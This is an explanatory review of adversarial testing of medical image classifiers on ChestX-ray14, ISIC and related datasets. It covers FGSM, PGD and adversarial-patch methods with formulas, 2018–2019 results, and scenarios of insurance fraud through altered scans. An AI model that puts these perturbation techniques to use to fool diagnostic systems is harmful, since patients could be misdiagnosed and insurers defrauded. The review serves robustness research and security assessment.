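# Adversarial testing of radiology and skin-lesion AI with NIH ChestX-ray14, ISIC and other public image collections

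## The image collections and how an adversarial test is run

A medical image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole and returns a diagnosis, or a probability for each of several diagnoses. Adversarial testing measures how easily someone can deliberately make a classifier fail. The tester alters an image, often so slightly that a doctor would see no difference, and checks whether the classifier's output becomes wrong. An image altered to produce a wrong output is called an adversarial example. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists misdiagnosis and insurance fraud among the harms that could follow if attackers used such images against real diagnostic systems.

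Few researchers who run these tests have access to a hospital's archive. Most download their images from a small number of public collections, mainly ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the ISIC Archive of skin lesions. Neither was built for security work, and the results depend a good deal on how the collections' makers gathered and labelled the images.

### ChestX-ray14

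The chest X-rays come from the NIH Clinical Center, a research hospital whose patients enrol as volunteers in clinical trials. The center announced the release on 27 September 2017 and noted that many of these patients had advanced lung disease (NIH Clinical Center, 2017). According to the center's *NIH Chest X-ray Dataset of 14 Common Thorax Disease Categories*, the collection holds about 60% of all the frontal chest X-rays in the hospital. It is therefore fairly representative of that hospital, but less representative of an ordinary emergency department.

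Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, described a first version with 108,948 images from 32,717 patients, dating from 1992 to 2015. It had eight disease labels: atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), effusion (fluid around the lung), infiltration, mass, nodule, pneumonia and pneumothorax (air between lung and chest wall). In an appendix they then added consolidation, oedema, emphysema, fibrosis, pleural thickening and hernia. This later version, ChestX-ray14, has more images (112,120) even though it has fewer patients (30,805). Both names are still used for the same collection, as in the title of a catalogue entry from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), *ChestX-ray8 (also referred to as ChestX-ray14)* (2026).

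The labels come from two text-mining programs, DNorm and MetaMap, which searched each radiologist's report for disease names. Wang and colleagues wrote grammatical rules to remove diseases that the radiologist had ruled out or mentioned only as a possibility. In their example, a report says in one phrase that the lungs are clear of three conditions. A simple pattern search tends to apply the negation only to the nearest disease, but rules that follow the grammatical links between words apply it to all three. An image can have several labels. In the final version, 60,412 images, a little over half, have no finding, while infiltration appears on 19,871, pneumonia on 1,353 and hernia on 227.

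The labels depend on the text-mining software. When the team expanded the list from eight diseases to fourteen, it also updated the software, and the number of images labeled with atelectasis rose from 5,789 to 11,535, although the collection grew by only about 3%. To check the new labels, two annotators marked up 900 of the hospital's reports by hand, and 94.4% of the labels the software assigned agreed with theirs. On reports from the OpenI collection in Indiana, agreement was 89.8% overall but only 44.4% for pneumonia. These checks compare labels with the text of reports, so they don't test whether the disease is visible in the X-ray.

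A chest X-ray usually measures about 2,000 by 3,000 pixels, and hospitals store it as a DICOM file, the standard medical format, which holds information about the patient and the scan along with the picture. Wang and colleagues shrank each image to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and the NIH distributes them as PNG files. A separate table lists each image's view and original size, and the patient's number, age and sex. Roughly 1,000 images have hand-drawn boxes around the disease. The NIH has never released the radiology reports.

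Anyone may download the collection and use it without restriction. Google Cloud, which hosts a copy, asks users to link to the NIH, credit it as the provider and cite Wang and colleagues. Google Cloud also offers two smaller sets of labels that radiologists made by looking at the images. One set covers four findings in 4,374 images, and the other covers all fourteen findings in 810 images. These sets are useful for attack studies because a radiologist has seen the disease that the attacker is trying to hide.

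### The ISIC Archive

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) is a partnership between universities and industry that aims to reduce deaths from skin cancer. It dates from 2013, according to *From Principles to Practice*, a talk by Kurtansky, one of the archive's administrators. The archive holds 1,203,225 images, of which 549,571 are public, by ISIC's own count, and hospitals in several countries contribute to it. Most of the images relevant here are dermoscopic, meaning they are taken with a device that removes the reflection from the skin's surface so that deeper structures are visible.

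Contributors keep adding images to the ISIC Archive, so citing the archive alone does not identify a test set. Attack studies mostly use one of the fixed sets that ISIC assembled for its yearly competitions, which began in 2016.

| Challenge | Classification task | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Melanoma or benign | 900 | 379 |
| 2017 | Three diagnoses | 2,000 | 600 |
| 2018 | Seven diagnoses | 10,015 | 1,512 |
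| 2019 | Eight diagnoses, plus a class for anything else | 25,331 | 8,238 |
| 2020 | Melanoma or benign, with several lesions per patient | 33,126 | 10,982 |
| 2024 | Skin cancer or not, in crops from total-body photographs | 401,059 | Undisclosed |

The 2018 training set is HAM10000, a collection of images from Austria and Australia that the Medical University of Vienna published. Many papers cite it by that name. The 2019 set combines HAM10000 with images from Barcelona and from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. A researcher who trains a model on the 2019 set and tests it on HAM10000 is therefore testing it on images it was trained on.

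*A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas* (Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues, 2021) describes how the 2020 set was built. The training images show lesions of 2,056 patients in New York, Barcelona, Vienna, Brisbane and Sydney, and a hospital in Athens supplied further images for the test set only. Every image has a patient number. The set has 584 melanomas (1.8% of the images), and a pathologist examined tissue from each one under a microscope. The evidence for the benign lesions is weaker. Doctors biopsied 1,424 of them, and the other 31,118 count as benign because experts agreed that they were or because the lesion showed no malignant change over at least six months of monitoring. The set also contains 425 exact duplicates, left in so that the public files match what competitors received. In HAM10000, pathologists confirmed somewhat more than half of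 the lesions, and the remaining diagnoses rest on follow-up, expert consensus or a microscope that images living skin.

For 2024, ISIC turned to small crops from three-dimensional whole-body photographs, with about the quality of a smartphone close-up. That year's training crops would make up nearly three quarters of the archive's public images, so the archive's total size is a poor guide to how many dermoscopic images it holds. The newest set, *MILK10k* (2025), pairs a dermoscopic image with an ordinary close-up for each of 5,240 lesions and covers 48 diagnoses, compared with seven in HAM10000.

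ISIC's images are free to access but carry more conditions than the NIH's. According to ISIC's *Frequently asked questions*, each image has its own licence. Some images are in the public domain, some require attribution, and some also forbid commercial use. ISIC's page of challenge files puts all the 2019 and 2020 images under the non-commercial licence. ISIC has also not released the correct diagnoses for the 2019 and 2020 test images. Outside researchers need those diagnoses to score an attack, so they generally have to set aside some of the training images as their own test set. Two papers on "ISIC 2019" may well have tested on different images as a result.

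### Other collections, and a common confusion

Experiments also use several other collections. CheXpert, from Stanford, has 224,316 chest X-rays, also with labels that software took from reports. MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston, has about 377,000 and is unusual in keeping them in DICOM format. PadChest, from a hospital in Spain, has more than 160,000, but under BIMCV's *PADCHEST Dataset Research Use Agreement* its users may not pass on copies or even share the download link outside their own organisation. This makes it awkward to publish a set of attacked images. The MedMNIST sets are thumbnails, originally 28 by 28 pixels, made by shrinking existing collections. ChestMNIST comes from ChestX-ray14, and DermaMNIST from HAM10000.

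In this literature, "Chest X-Ray" often refers to the paediatric pneumonia set rather than to any of these collections. That set contains about 5,860 X-rays of young children from a hospital in Guangzhou, each labelled pneumonia or normal. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) use the name this way in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, which becomes clear only in their description of the data. Their models classify about 97% of the children's X-rays correctly before any attack. Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh (2018), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks to tell disease from no disease on ChestX-ray14 and got 70% to 73%. An attack that halves accuracy would therefore reduce it to about 48% in the first case and about 36% in the second.

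### Setting up a test

Before an attack, the tester has to decide what counts as a right answer. ChestX-ray14 has fourteen yes-or-no labels per image, so a model that predicts all of them has fourteen outputs that an attacker might want to change. Many researchers simplify the task. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, for example, merged all fourteen diseases into a single "disease" class and set it against "no finding", which is simpler but puts hernia and pneumonia in the same class. Skin-lesion studies similarly choose between predicting HAM10000's seven diagnoses and separating melanoma from everything else.

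The researcher next divides the images into training and test sets, ideally by patient rather than by image. ChestX-ray14 has on average 3.6 images per patient. If some of a patient's X-rays are in the training set and others in the test set, the model can score well by picking up on that person's anatomy, which inflates its accuracy before the attack. Wang and colleagues divided the ChestX-ray14 patients, with about 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing, and published the lists so that others could use the same division. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues instead describe a random selection of images: 95,128 for training, 16,792 for validation and 200 for the attacks. Many of those 200 images therefore probably belong to patients whose other X-rays were used in training. Skin-lesion images often can't be properly divided by patient. The 2020 set has patient numbers, but the 2019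 set identifies only the lesion, so a researcher can keep two photographs of one mole together but not two moles of one person.

To train the network, the tester first shrinks the images, commonly to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves about a twentieth of the pixels in the NIH's files. The tester also rescales the brightness values from the usual range of 0 to 255 to a range of 0 to 1. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the correct labels. The attacks usually work on the small, rescaled images rather than on the files the hospital stored.

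The tester then chooses a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute exactly how the loss responds to each pixel. Rodriguez and colleagues chose this setting because it is the worst case for the defender. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights. Some black-box attackers can send images to the model and see either the output probabilities or only the final diagnosis. Others have no access to the model, so they craft images on a surrogate model of their own and hope that these fool the target too.

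Researchers do not use "black-box" consistently. Rodriguez and colleagues use it to mean that the attacker knows nothing about the target's design, weights or training data. In their black-box tests, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues crafted images on one network and tried them on another, but they had trained both on the same X-rays. An outsider would rarely have that advantage, so their figures probably overstate how well such an attack would work.

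An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "benign nevus" for a melanoma. With only two classes, the two are the same because there is only one wrong answer.

Last, the tester sets the perturbation budget, written as epsilon (ε), which is the largest change allowed to any pixel. An epsilon of 8/255 lets each pixel become brighter or darker by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, about 3% of the full range. Units vary between papers. Rodriguez and colleagues test values up to 10, which must mean 10 steps out of 255, because a pixel scaled from 0 to 1 can't change by more than 1.

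### The two standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the image in a single step. Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for its correct label, $\theta$ for the model's weights and $L$ for the loss. The attacker computes the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which has one number per pixel: positive if making that pixel slightly brighter would raise the loss, negative if it would lower it. FGSM ignores the size of these numbers, keeps only their signs, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

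$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

For a targeted attack the attacker puts the label he wants in place of the correct one and subtracts instead of adding, since he now wants the loss for that label to go down:

$$x_{adv} = x - \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{target})\right)$$

The weakness of FGSM is that it computes the gradient once, at the original image, and then takes a full-sized step as if the gradient stayed the same along the way. In a neural network it doesn't. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

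$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x^t} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the size of a step. The symbol $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ stands for the projection, which pulls back any pixel that has strayed further than epsilon from its original value. Suppose a pixel starts at brightness 120 with a budget of 2 and a step of 1. Two steps upward take it to 122, and a third would take it to 123, whereupon the projection puts it back to 122. Attackers often begin from a random point within the budget rather than from the original image. The switch for targeted attacks is the same as for FGSM, a minus sign and the target label. (The formula for PGD as Rodriguez and colleagues print it has the target label with a plus sign, which would push the image away from the target.)

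PGD's extra steps can make it much more effective than FGSM. Rodriguez and colleagues ran both attacks on the paediatric pneumonia set with an epsilon of one brightness level, using 20 steps for PGD, each a tenth of epsilon. The accuracy of a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, fell from 96.9% to 9.4% under FGSM and to 0.8% under PGD.

PGD searches for the worst change within the budget but may miss it, so a model's accuracy under PGD is an upper limit on its accuracy against a perfect attacker. Dong and colleagues slightly overstate the method when they describe it as the way to obtain the worst-case example. If a model does well under PGD, it may be robust, or the attack may have been too weak.

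### Why tiny changes add up

A change of one brightness step, which no radiologist could see, can affect a classifier's diagnosis. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so that the score is $s = w \cdot x + b$. A score above zero means "disease". A greyscale image of 224 by 224 has 50,176 pixels, so the model has 50,176 weights. Suppose their average absolute size is 0.001.

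The attacker wants to raise the score. He makes a pixel brighter by 1/255 where its weight is positive and darker by 1/255 where its weight is negative, so every single change pushes the score up. In a linear model this is exactly what FGSM does. The total is

$$\Delta s = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \frac{1}{255} \times 50{,}176 \times 0.001 \approx 0.197$$

An average pixel contributes only about 0.000004 to this shift. The effect comes from fifty thousand pixels all moving the score in the same direction. Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because about half of the pixel changes raise it and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. If all the weights have the same size, random noise typically moves the score by about 0.0009, which is 224 times less than the attack does. The worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the shift from random noise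 grows only with the square root of that number. A classifier can therefore classify a grainy X-ray correctly and still fail on an attacked one that looks cleaner.

A shift of 0.197 would change the classification only for images close to the borderline. If the model turns its score into a probability with the usual logistic function, an image at exactly 50% moves to about 55%. With a budget of 8/255, the shift is eight times larger, about 1.57, and the same image moves to 83%. A colour skin photograph has three values per pixel, so the shift triples if the weights have the same average size.

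A deep network is not linear, but according to Goodfellow and co-authors, as summarised by Dong and colleagues, the explanation still applies because networks behave nearly linearly over the small distances that the attack needs. Others have since put more weight on which features a network learns from its data.

### Scoring

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the output becomes wrong. The two often do not add up to 100%, because researchers differ on which images they count.

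An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy before the attack and the denominator used. In one run by Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, the network Inception-ResNet-v2 classified 140 of 200 test X-rays correctly (70%). Under a black-box attack called local search, which looks for the few pixels that most affect the output, it still classified 130 correctly, a robust accuracy of 65%. If the attack left alone the 60 images the model had already got wrong, it spoiled 10 images. Its success rate is then about 7% of the 140 images originally classified correctly. Counting every wrong output among the 200 images gives 35%, but the model had made most of those mistakes before the attack. The 7% is the fairer measure of the attack, while robust accuracy better reflects what a patient would face.

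Accuracy can be misleading when one class is rare. On the 2020 ISIC training images, a program that always answered "benign" would be right in 98.2% of cases but miss every melanoma. Many medical studies therefore report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Wang and colleagues reported values on ChestX-ray14 between 0.66 for pneumonia and 0.87 for hernia, with no attacker involved. An attack can lower the value below 0.5 and even to 0, at which point the model scores every diseased image below every healthy one.

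Accuracy depends on where the tester draws the line between "disease" and "healthy", but AUROC does not, so an attack can change one much more than the other. When Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues lowered the contrast of their X-rays just far enough to change the answer, the accuracy of their second network, NASNet-Large, fell from 73% to 41%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. Its AUROC fell only from 0.77 to 0.66, so the network still tended to rank diseased images above healthy ones. With 200 test images, though, an accuracy near 70% is uncertain by about six percentage points either way, so small differences between attacks or networks may be due to chance.

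## The first tests on chest X-rays and skin lesions in 2018

By 2018 researchers had spent several years fooling classifiers of everyday photographs, but almost nobody had tried the same attacks on medical images until two groups did so that spring. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) attacked three classifiers they had built to detect pneumothorax in chest X-rays, melanoma in dermoscopic images, and diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They chose these tasks because the images were public and the tasks were among the best-known successes of medical AI.

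### The two classifiers

For the X-ray task, the team took every image in ChestX-ray14 labelled "pneumothorax" and used images labelled "no finding" as healthy controls. If a patient had images of both kinds, they dropped that patient's healthy ones. They divided the patients at random, about 85% for training and 15% for testing. This task is easier than a radiologist's because it includes no X-rays that show pneumonia or a mass but no pneumothorax.

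For the melanoma task, they downloaded images of benign and malignant melanocytic lesions (moles and melanomas) from the ISIC website and again split them 85 to 15. They do not name a challenge set or give a download date.

Each classifier was a ResNet-50 already trained to recognise everyday objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The team then trained it on medical images, which they rotated and flipped at random for variety. They did not tune the settings further because the networks already performed reasonably well.

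### The attacks

The first attack was PGD with 20 steps, which could change each pixel value by at most 0.02. Finlayson and colleagues do not state the pixel scale, but their published code for the other attack, *craft_attack_patch.py*, uses values from −1 to 1. PGD probably used the same scale, since both attacks targeted the same trained networks. In that case, 0.02 is 1% of the full range, or about 2.5 levels on the usual 0–255 brightness scale. If pixel values instead ran from 0 to 1, it would be about 5 levels. Either change is very hard to see.

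The second attack was the adversarial patch, a conspicuous picture that covers part of the image, rather like a sticker. PGD has to compute a new pattern for every image, whereas the attacker makes a patch once and can paste it onto any image. Finlayson and colleagues took the method from Brown and co-authors, who had published it the year before. The aim is to find the patch $\hat{p}$ that makes the classifier most confident, on average, in the label the attacker wants:

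$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{X,L,T}\left[\log P\left(\hat{y} \mid A(p, X, L, T)\right)\right]$$

$X$ is a training image, $L$ is a location, $T$ is a rotation and size, and $\hat{y}$ is the label the attacker wants. $A$ pastes the patch onto the image. The average is taken over images, locations, rotations and sizes, so a patch that works only in one corner or on one patient scores badly.

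In the published code, the patch starts as plain grey. The program pastes it onto eight training images, each time at a random position, angle and size, and runs the classifier on them. It then computes how the loss for the target label responds to each pixel of the patch and adjusts those pixels to lower the loss, much as ordinary training adjusts a network's weights. The training images and the classifier's weights stay fixed. The program repeats this with the next eight images until it has gone through the training set.

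For the tests, the team set the patch size to 0.4 of the image's width. The patch in the code is round, so at this size it covers about an eighth of the image. The code uses two patches per task, for instance one that pushes the classification of benign moles towards "malignant" and one that pushes that of melanomas towards "benign".

A patch of that size may hide the disease, which alone could make a classifier fail. As a control, the team made "natural" patches from the real images that the classifier most confidently assigned to the target class. They pasted these on at the same size, also with random rotation.

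Finlayson and colleagues ran both attacks in two versions. In the white-box version, they crafted the images using the classifier under attack. In what they called the black-box version, they crafted the images using a second, independently trained ResNet-50 and then tested them on the first. The two networks shared an architecture, which an outside attacker would have to guess. Finlayson and colleagues argue that the guess would often be right, because nearly all successful published medical classifiers start from one of a few ImageNet networks. The second network also seems to have been trained on the same images as the first, which gave the attack a further advantage. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) later examined the effect of that advantage.

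### Results

| Test images | X-ray accuracy | X-ray AUROC | Skin-lesion accuracy | Skin-lesion AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.9% | 0.937 | 87.6% | 0.858 |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0.000 | 0% | 0.000 |
| PGD, black-box | 15.1% | 0.014 | 37.9% | 0.071 |
| Natural patch (control) | 92.1% | 0.539 | 67.5% | 0.482 |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0% | 0.000 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 9.7% | 0.004 | 1.37% | 0.000 |

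White-box PGD made both classifiers wrong on every test image, with an average confidence of 100%. Their average confidence on unaltered images was lower, at 96.1% for the X-rays and 94.1% for the skin lesions. A hospital that sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor would therefore have missed all of the errors caused by the attack.

Black-box PGD reduced the AUROC on skin lesions to 0.071, close to the worst possible value of 0, although the attack looks much weaker when measured by accuracy, which was still 37.9%. If the network had recognised 37.9% of the melanomas and the same share of the benign moles, both images would have been on the correct side of the dividing line, and so in the correct order, in at least 14% of melanoma-mole pairs (0.379 × 0.379). The AUROC would then have been at least 0.14, twice the actual value. The network must therefore have recognised one class at least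 about twice as often as the other. Finlayson and colleagues don't report which class it was, although missed melanomas and needless operations are very different harms.

The natural patch barely changed accuracy on X-rays, from 94.9% to 92.1%, but it lowered AUROC from 0.937 to 0.539, which is close to guessing. This can happen when most of the test images are healthy, because a program that always answers "healthy" then has a high accuracy but an AUROC of only 0.5. Finlayson and colleagues do not give the share of healthy images. But more than half of ChestX-ray14 has no finding, and pneumothorax is only one of fourteen diseases in the rest, so healthy images were very probably a large majority. If so, the 94.9% accuracy on unaltered images is also less impressive, and the AUROC of 0.937 is better evidence that the network had learned to detect pneumothorax.

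The low AUROC also makes the control harder to interpret, because an ordinary patch barely reduces the X-ray classifier's accuracy but leaves both classifiers' AUROC close to chance. Part of the fall in AUROC probably comes from the design of the control, in which diseased images got a piece of a very healthy-looking image and healthy images got a piece of a very diseased-looking one. The adversarial patch still had a much larger effect than the ordinary one. The white-box version made both classifiers wrong on every image, and the black-box version made them wrong on more than 90% of images.

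### Ten attacks on ChestX-ray14

Later in 2018, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues pointed out that Finlayson's team had tried only PGD on chest X-rays (the patches came in a later version of the paper). Asgari Taghanaki's team ran ten attacks on their own two networks, which classified X-rays as "disease" or "no finding". Five of the attacks, including FGSM and PGD, use the model's gradient. Two more, local search and the single-pixel attack, need only its output probabilities. The remaining three blur the image, lower its contrast or add random noise, and the attacker only has to see the model's final answer. In every case the software looked for the smallest change that flipped the answer.

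In the white-box setting, the gradient attacks reduced accuracy from about 70% to 0%, or to 1% in one case. The single-pixel attack changed no answers. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues attributed this to the X-rays being grey, since less can be changed in a grey pixel than in a coloured one. A simpler reason may be that one pixel among tens of thousands has very little effect on the diagnosis, whatever its colour.

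They also describe the attacks that don't use gradients as almost unsuccessful in the white-box setting, but by their own figures, blur reduced the accuracy of the two networks to 4% and 6%. A fairer criticism, which their findings support, is that the blurred, low-contrast and noisy images were mostly easy to spot with the naked eye, while the gradient attacks were hard to see.

When they crafted images on one network and tested them on the other, the gradient attacks left accuracy at 43% to 53%, while Finlayson's black-box attack had left only 15% on X-rays. One likely reason is that the two networks here had different architectures. Another is that these attacks searched for the smallest change that would fool the first network. After a successful attack, that network typically gave the wrong answer a probability of only 0.50 to 0.55, so the image had barely crossed its decision boundary,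 and a second network with a slightly different boundary may still classify it correctly. Finlayson's team used the full amount of change they allowed, and their images fooled the second network with an average confidence above 90%.

A black-box attack using X-rays with contrast lowered to fool NASNet-Large raised the accuracy of Inception-ResNet-v2 from 70% to 81% and its AUROC from 0.75 to 0.84. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues do not discuss this improvement. A possible explanation is that the attack lowers the contrast until a correct answer becomes wrong, so the amount of contrast reduction depends on the correct label. Inception-ResNet-v2 may have benefited from that information.

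The team also tested a change to both networks' pooling steps, which replace a small neighbourhood of values with a single number, normally the largest. When they used the average instead, the local search attack stopped working on NASNet-Large, whose accuracy under attack rose from 32% to 72%. But Inception-ResNet-v2 became more vulnerable to random noise, and its accuracy under that noise fell from 32% to 14%. Average pooling gave no protection against the white-box gradient attacks.

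### Equal accuracy, unequal robustness

The other group that published in the spring of 2018, Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues, was less interested in security. *Generalizability vs. Robustness* (2018) proposed using attacks to choose between models that look equally good on ordinary test images. For skin lesions, the group used the Dermofit library instead of ISIC. Dermofit has 1,300 images in ten diagnostic classes, which they split by patient into halves for training and testing.

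Paschali and colleagues fine-tuned three networks pretrained on ImageNet: InceptionV3, InceptionV4 and the much smaller MobileNet. They then attacked each one with images crafted on separately trained networks of all three types. They used FGSM, DeepFool, which moves an image step by step towards the nearest point where the diagnosis changes, and the saliency map attack, which alters the pixels with the greatest influence on the output. The last two columns are averages of the accuracies they report for each source of attacked images.

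| Network | Unaltered images | Under FGSM | Under all three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 71% | 52% | 64% |
| InceptionV4 | 80–81% | 43% | 63% |
| MobileNet | 80–81% | 27% | 56% |

InceptionV4 and MobileNet are equally accurate on unaltered images, but under FGSM MobileNet's accuracy is 16 points lower. With about 650 test images, that gap is too large to be chance. Someone who looked only at accuracy on unaltered images might well choose MobileNet because it is smaller.

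Paschali and colleagues also stress that InceptionV3, the least accurate of the three, lost the least accuracy under attack, an average of 7 points compared with 17 for InceptionV4. But because InceptionV3 started lower, the two ended up almost equally accurate under attack, and the remaining accuracy would matter more to a patient than the size of the drop. Their suggestion that deeper networks resist attacks better is also weak, because it is based on only three networks, which differ in many ways besides depth.

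FGSM caused nearly all the loss of accuracy in this experiment. One InceptionV3 had 73% accuracy on DeepFool images crafted on another InceptionV3, slightly more than on unaltered images. DeepFool stops soon after the attacked network's classification changes, so this fits the weak black-box results on chest X-rays. Attacks that look for the smallest possible change seem to transfer poorly to other networks.

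### Who would want to attack a medical classifier

Finlayson and colleagues discussed motive as much as technique. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and they cite an estimate that medical fraud totaled up to $272 billion in 2011. Insurers often require a particular test result before they pay for a treatment. The team expected insurers to eventually require a classifier's confirmation too. Anyone who could secretly control the classifier's answer could then control the payment.

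Their main example is a Florida dermatologist sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than three thousand unnecessary operations. If an insurer ran every photograph of a mole through a melanoma classifier before paying for its removal, a dishonest dermatologist could add noise to pictures of harmless moles so that the classifier classified them as malignant. He could also restrict himself to borderline moles, on which specialists disagree, so that an auditor looking at the picture could not show that "malignant" was wrong.

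Drug companies might be similarly tempted. The team cites a median revenue of $1.67 billion for a cancer drug within four years of approval. Researchers often judge these drugs partly by whether tumours shrink on scans, and regulators may come to let software do the measuring. A company could then add noise to the scans taken after treatment. An insurer could also cheat if the rules obliged it to pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier found diabetic eye disease. It could alter the mildly positive images to reduce the number of operations.

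A year later the team published a follow-up for a wider readership in *Science*, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019). According to *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), they wrote it for readers in medicine and policy, with three new co-authors from Harvard Law School and the MIT Media Lab. The paper added cases that are harder to condemn. A doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid painkiller might word the medical record so that the prescription gets past an insurer's risk model. A dermatologist might angle the camera so that the classifier gives the answer she wants. This is hard to call fraud, since she is allowed to hold the camera at any angle.

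### Is the threat realistic?

"There are a lot of easier ways to defraud the system, frankly," Matthew Lungren, a radiology AI researcher at Stanford, told the news site Axios for *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019). For example, a doctor can bill for a more expensive procedure than the one performed and, if the insurer requires a picture, send one of another patient's melanoma.

Finlayson and colleagues had addressed the point about swapped pictures in 2018. X-rays, retinal images and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones or search for the same picture in other claims. Adversarial noise would pass both checks because the image would still show the right patient. In *Science*, they predicted an arms race in which fraudsters would start with swapped pictures, and adversarial noise would become worth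 the trouble only after insurers learned to catch the swaps. They added that inflated billing was already widespread, so the incentive existed.

Much of Lungren's argument holds even if this reply is right, because adversarial noise would become a problem only if insurers start to rely on image classifiers and then get good at detecting swapped images. The fingerprint argument is also weaker for moles than for chests, because an insurer may have no earlier photograph of the same mole to compare.

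Bram van Ginneken, a professor of medical image analysis at Radboud University, told Communications of the ACM that the problem would be serious only if the attack took place inside the scanner, which he thought unlikely. Afterwards the hospital stores the image in a database and protects it, for example with a hash, a short code computed from the file that no longer matches if anyone alters a pixel. Finlayson and colleagues also propose a hash, stored at the moment of capture, but they describe it as a safeguard that health care still has to introduce. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* is less reassuring about hospital security too, reporting that imaging systems have the most security issues of all connected medical devices and that the DICOM standard dates from before cybersecurity was a concern. A hash would also not stop a dishonest doctor who puts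 a patch on the lens, because the camera would record an already altered image.

Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found such an attack in health care. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, a review of the obstacles to clinical AI, likewise called the risk "somewhat theoretical at present". These statements don't establish whether that is still true in 2026. An attack on borderline images would also be very hard to recognise afterwards, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence that none have happened than it would be for most crimes.

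The writer Tom Slee made a different kind of criticism in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning* (2019). He observed that the correct answer for a single patient is often unknown in medicine, so nobody can reliably separate an attack from a workaround, in which a doctor changes the input to correct the model's mistake. Hashes would block both. He concluded that the *Science* article mostly takes the insurer's side and would turn doctors into supervised data-entry clerks. The article is more balanced than that, since the opioid example is such a workaround and the 2018 paper includes an insurer among its attackers. But Slee is right about the remedy. A hash can show that someone changed an image after capture, but not whether the change made the diagnosis better or worse.

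Finlayson and colleagues did not ask hospitals to wait for classifiers that resist every attack, because they thought these were a long way off and that holding back useful software in the meantime might do more harm than good. Slee also objected to this, arguing that if hospitals buy the software first and pay for safeguards later, the price they compare with a doctor's salary leaves out part of the cost.

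## Why medical classifiers fail at small perturbations, and whether attacked images can be detected

Finlayson's team let each pixel change by 1% or 2% of its range and did not look for the smallest change that would fool the classifier. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) searched for that minimum in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*. They concluded that medical classifiers fail under much smaller changes than classifiers of everyday photographs, but that software can easily detect the attacked images. Later work supports the first conclusion better than it supports their explanation for it. The conclusion about detection seems to hold only if the attacker does not try to avoid being detected.

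### How small a change is enough

Ma's team used X-rays from ChestX-ray14, skin-lesion images from the ISIC Archive, and retinal photographs. The basic X-ray task had two classes, "pneumothorax" and "no finding", with 53,219 images for training and 8,383 for testing. A three-class set added images labelled "mass", and a four-class set also added "nodule". The skin task was to separate benign from malignant lesions, with 18,438 training images but only 533 test images. Every classifier was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

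They ran four untargeted white-box attacks with budgets from 0.2/255 to 5/255: FGSM, PGD, the basic iterative method (BIM) and the Carlini-Wagner attack. BIM is much like PGD without the random starting point. Carlini-Wagner also takes many small steps, but it tries to shrink the gap between the network's raw score for the correct class and its highest score for any other class. The table gives accuracy at a budget of 1/255.

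| Attack | X-rays, 2 classes | X-rays, 3 classes | X-rays, 4 classes | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 90.0% | 84.3% | 87.6% |
| FGSM | 1.9% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 30.0% |
| BIM | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| PGD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |

Even with a perturbation of 0.3/255, PGD reduced accuracy to below 1% on all three X-ray sets, and slightly lower with more classes. A change of 0.3 brightness steps is hard to deliver in practice, because an ordinary 8-bit image file stores only whole steps and saving the attacked X-ray would round most of the change away. To preserve it, the attacker would have to feed the altered numbers directly into the network.

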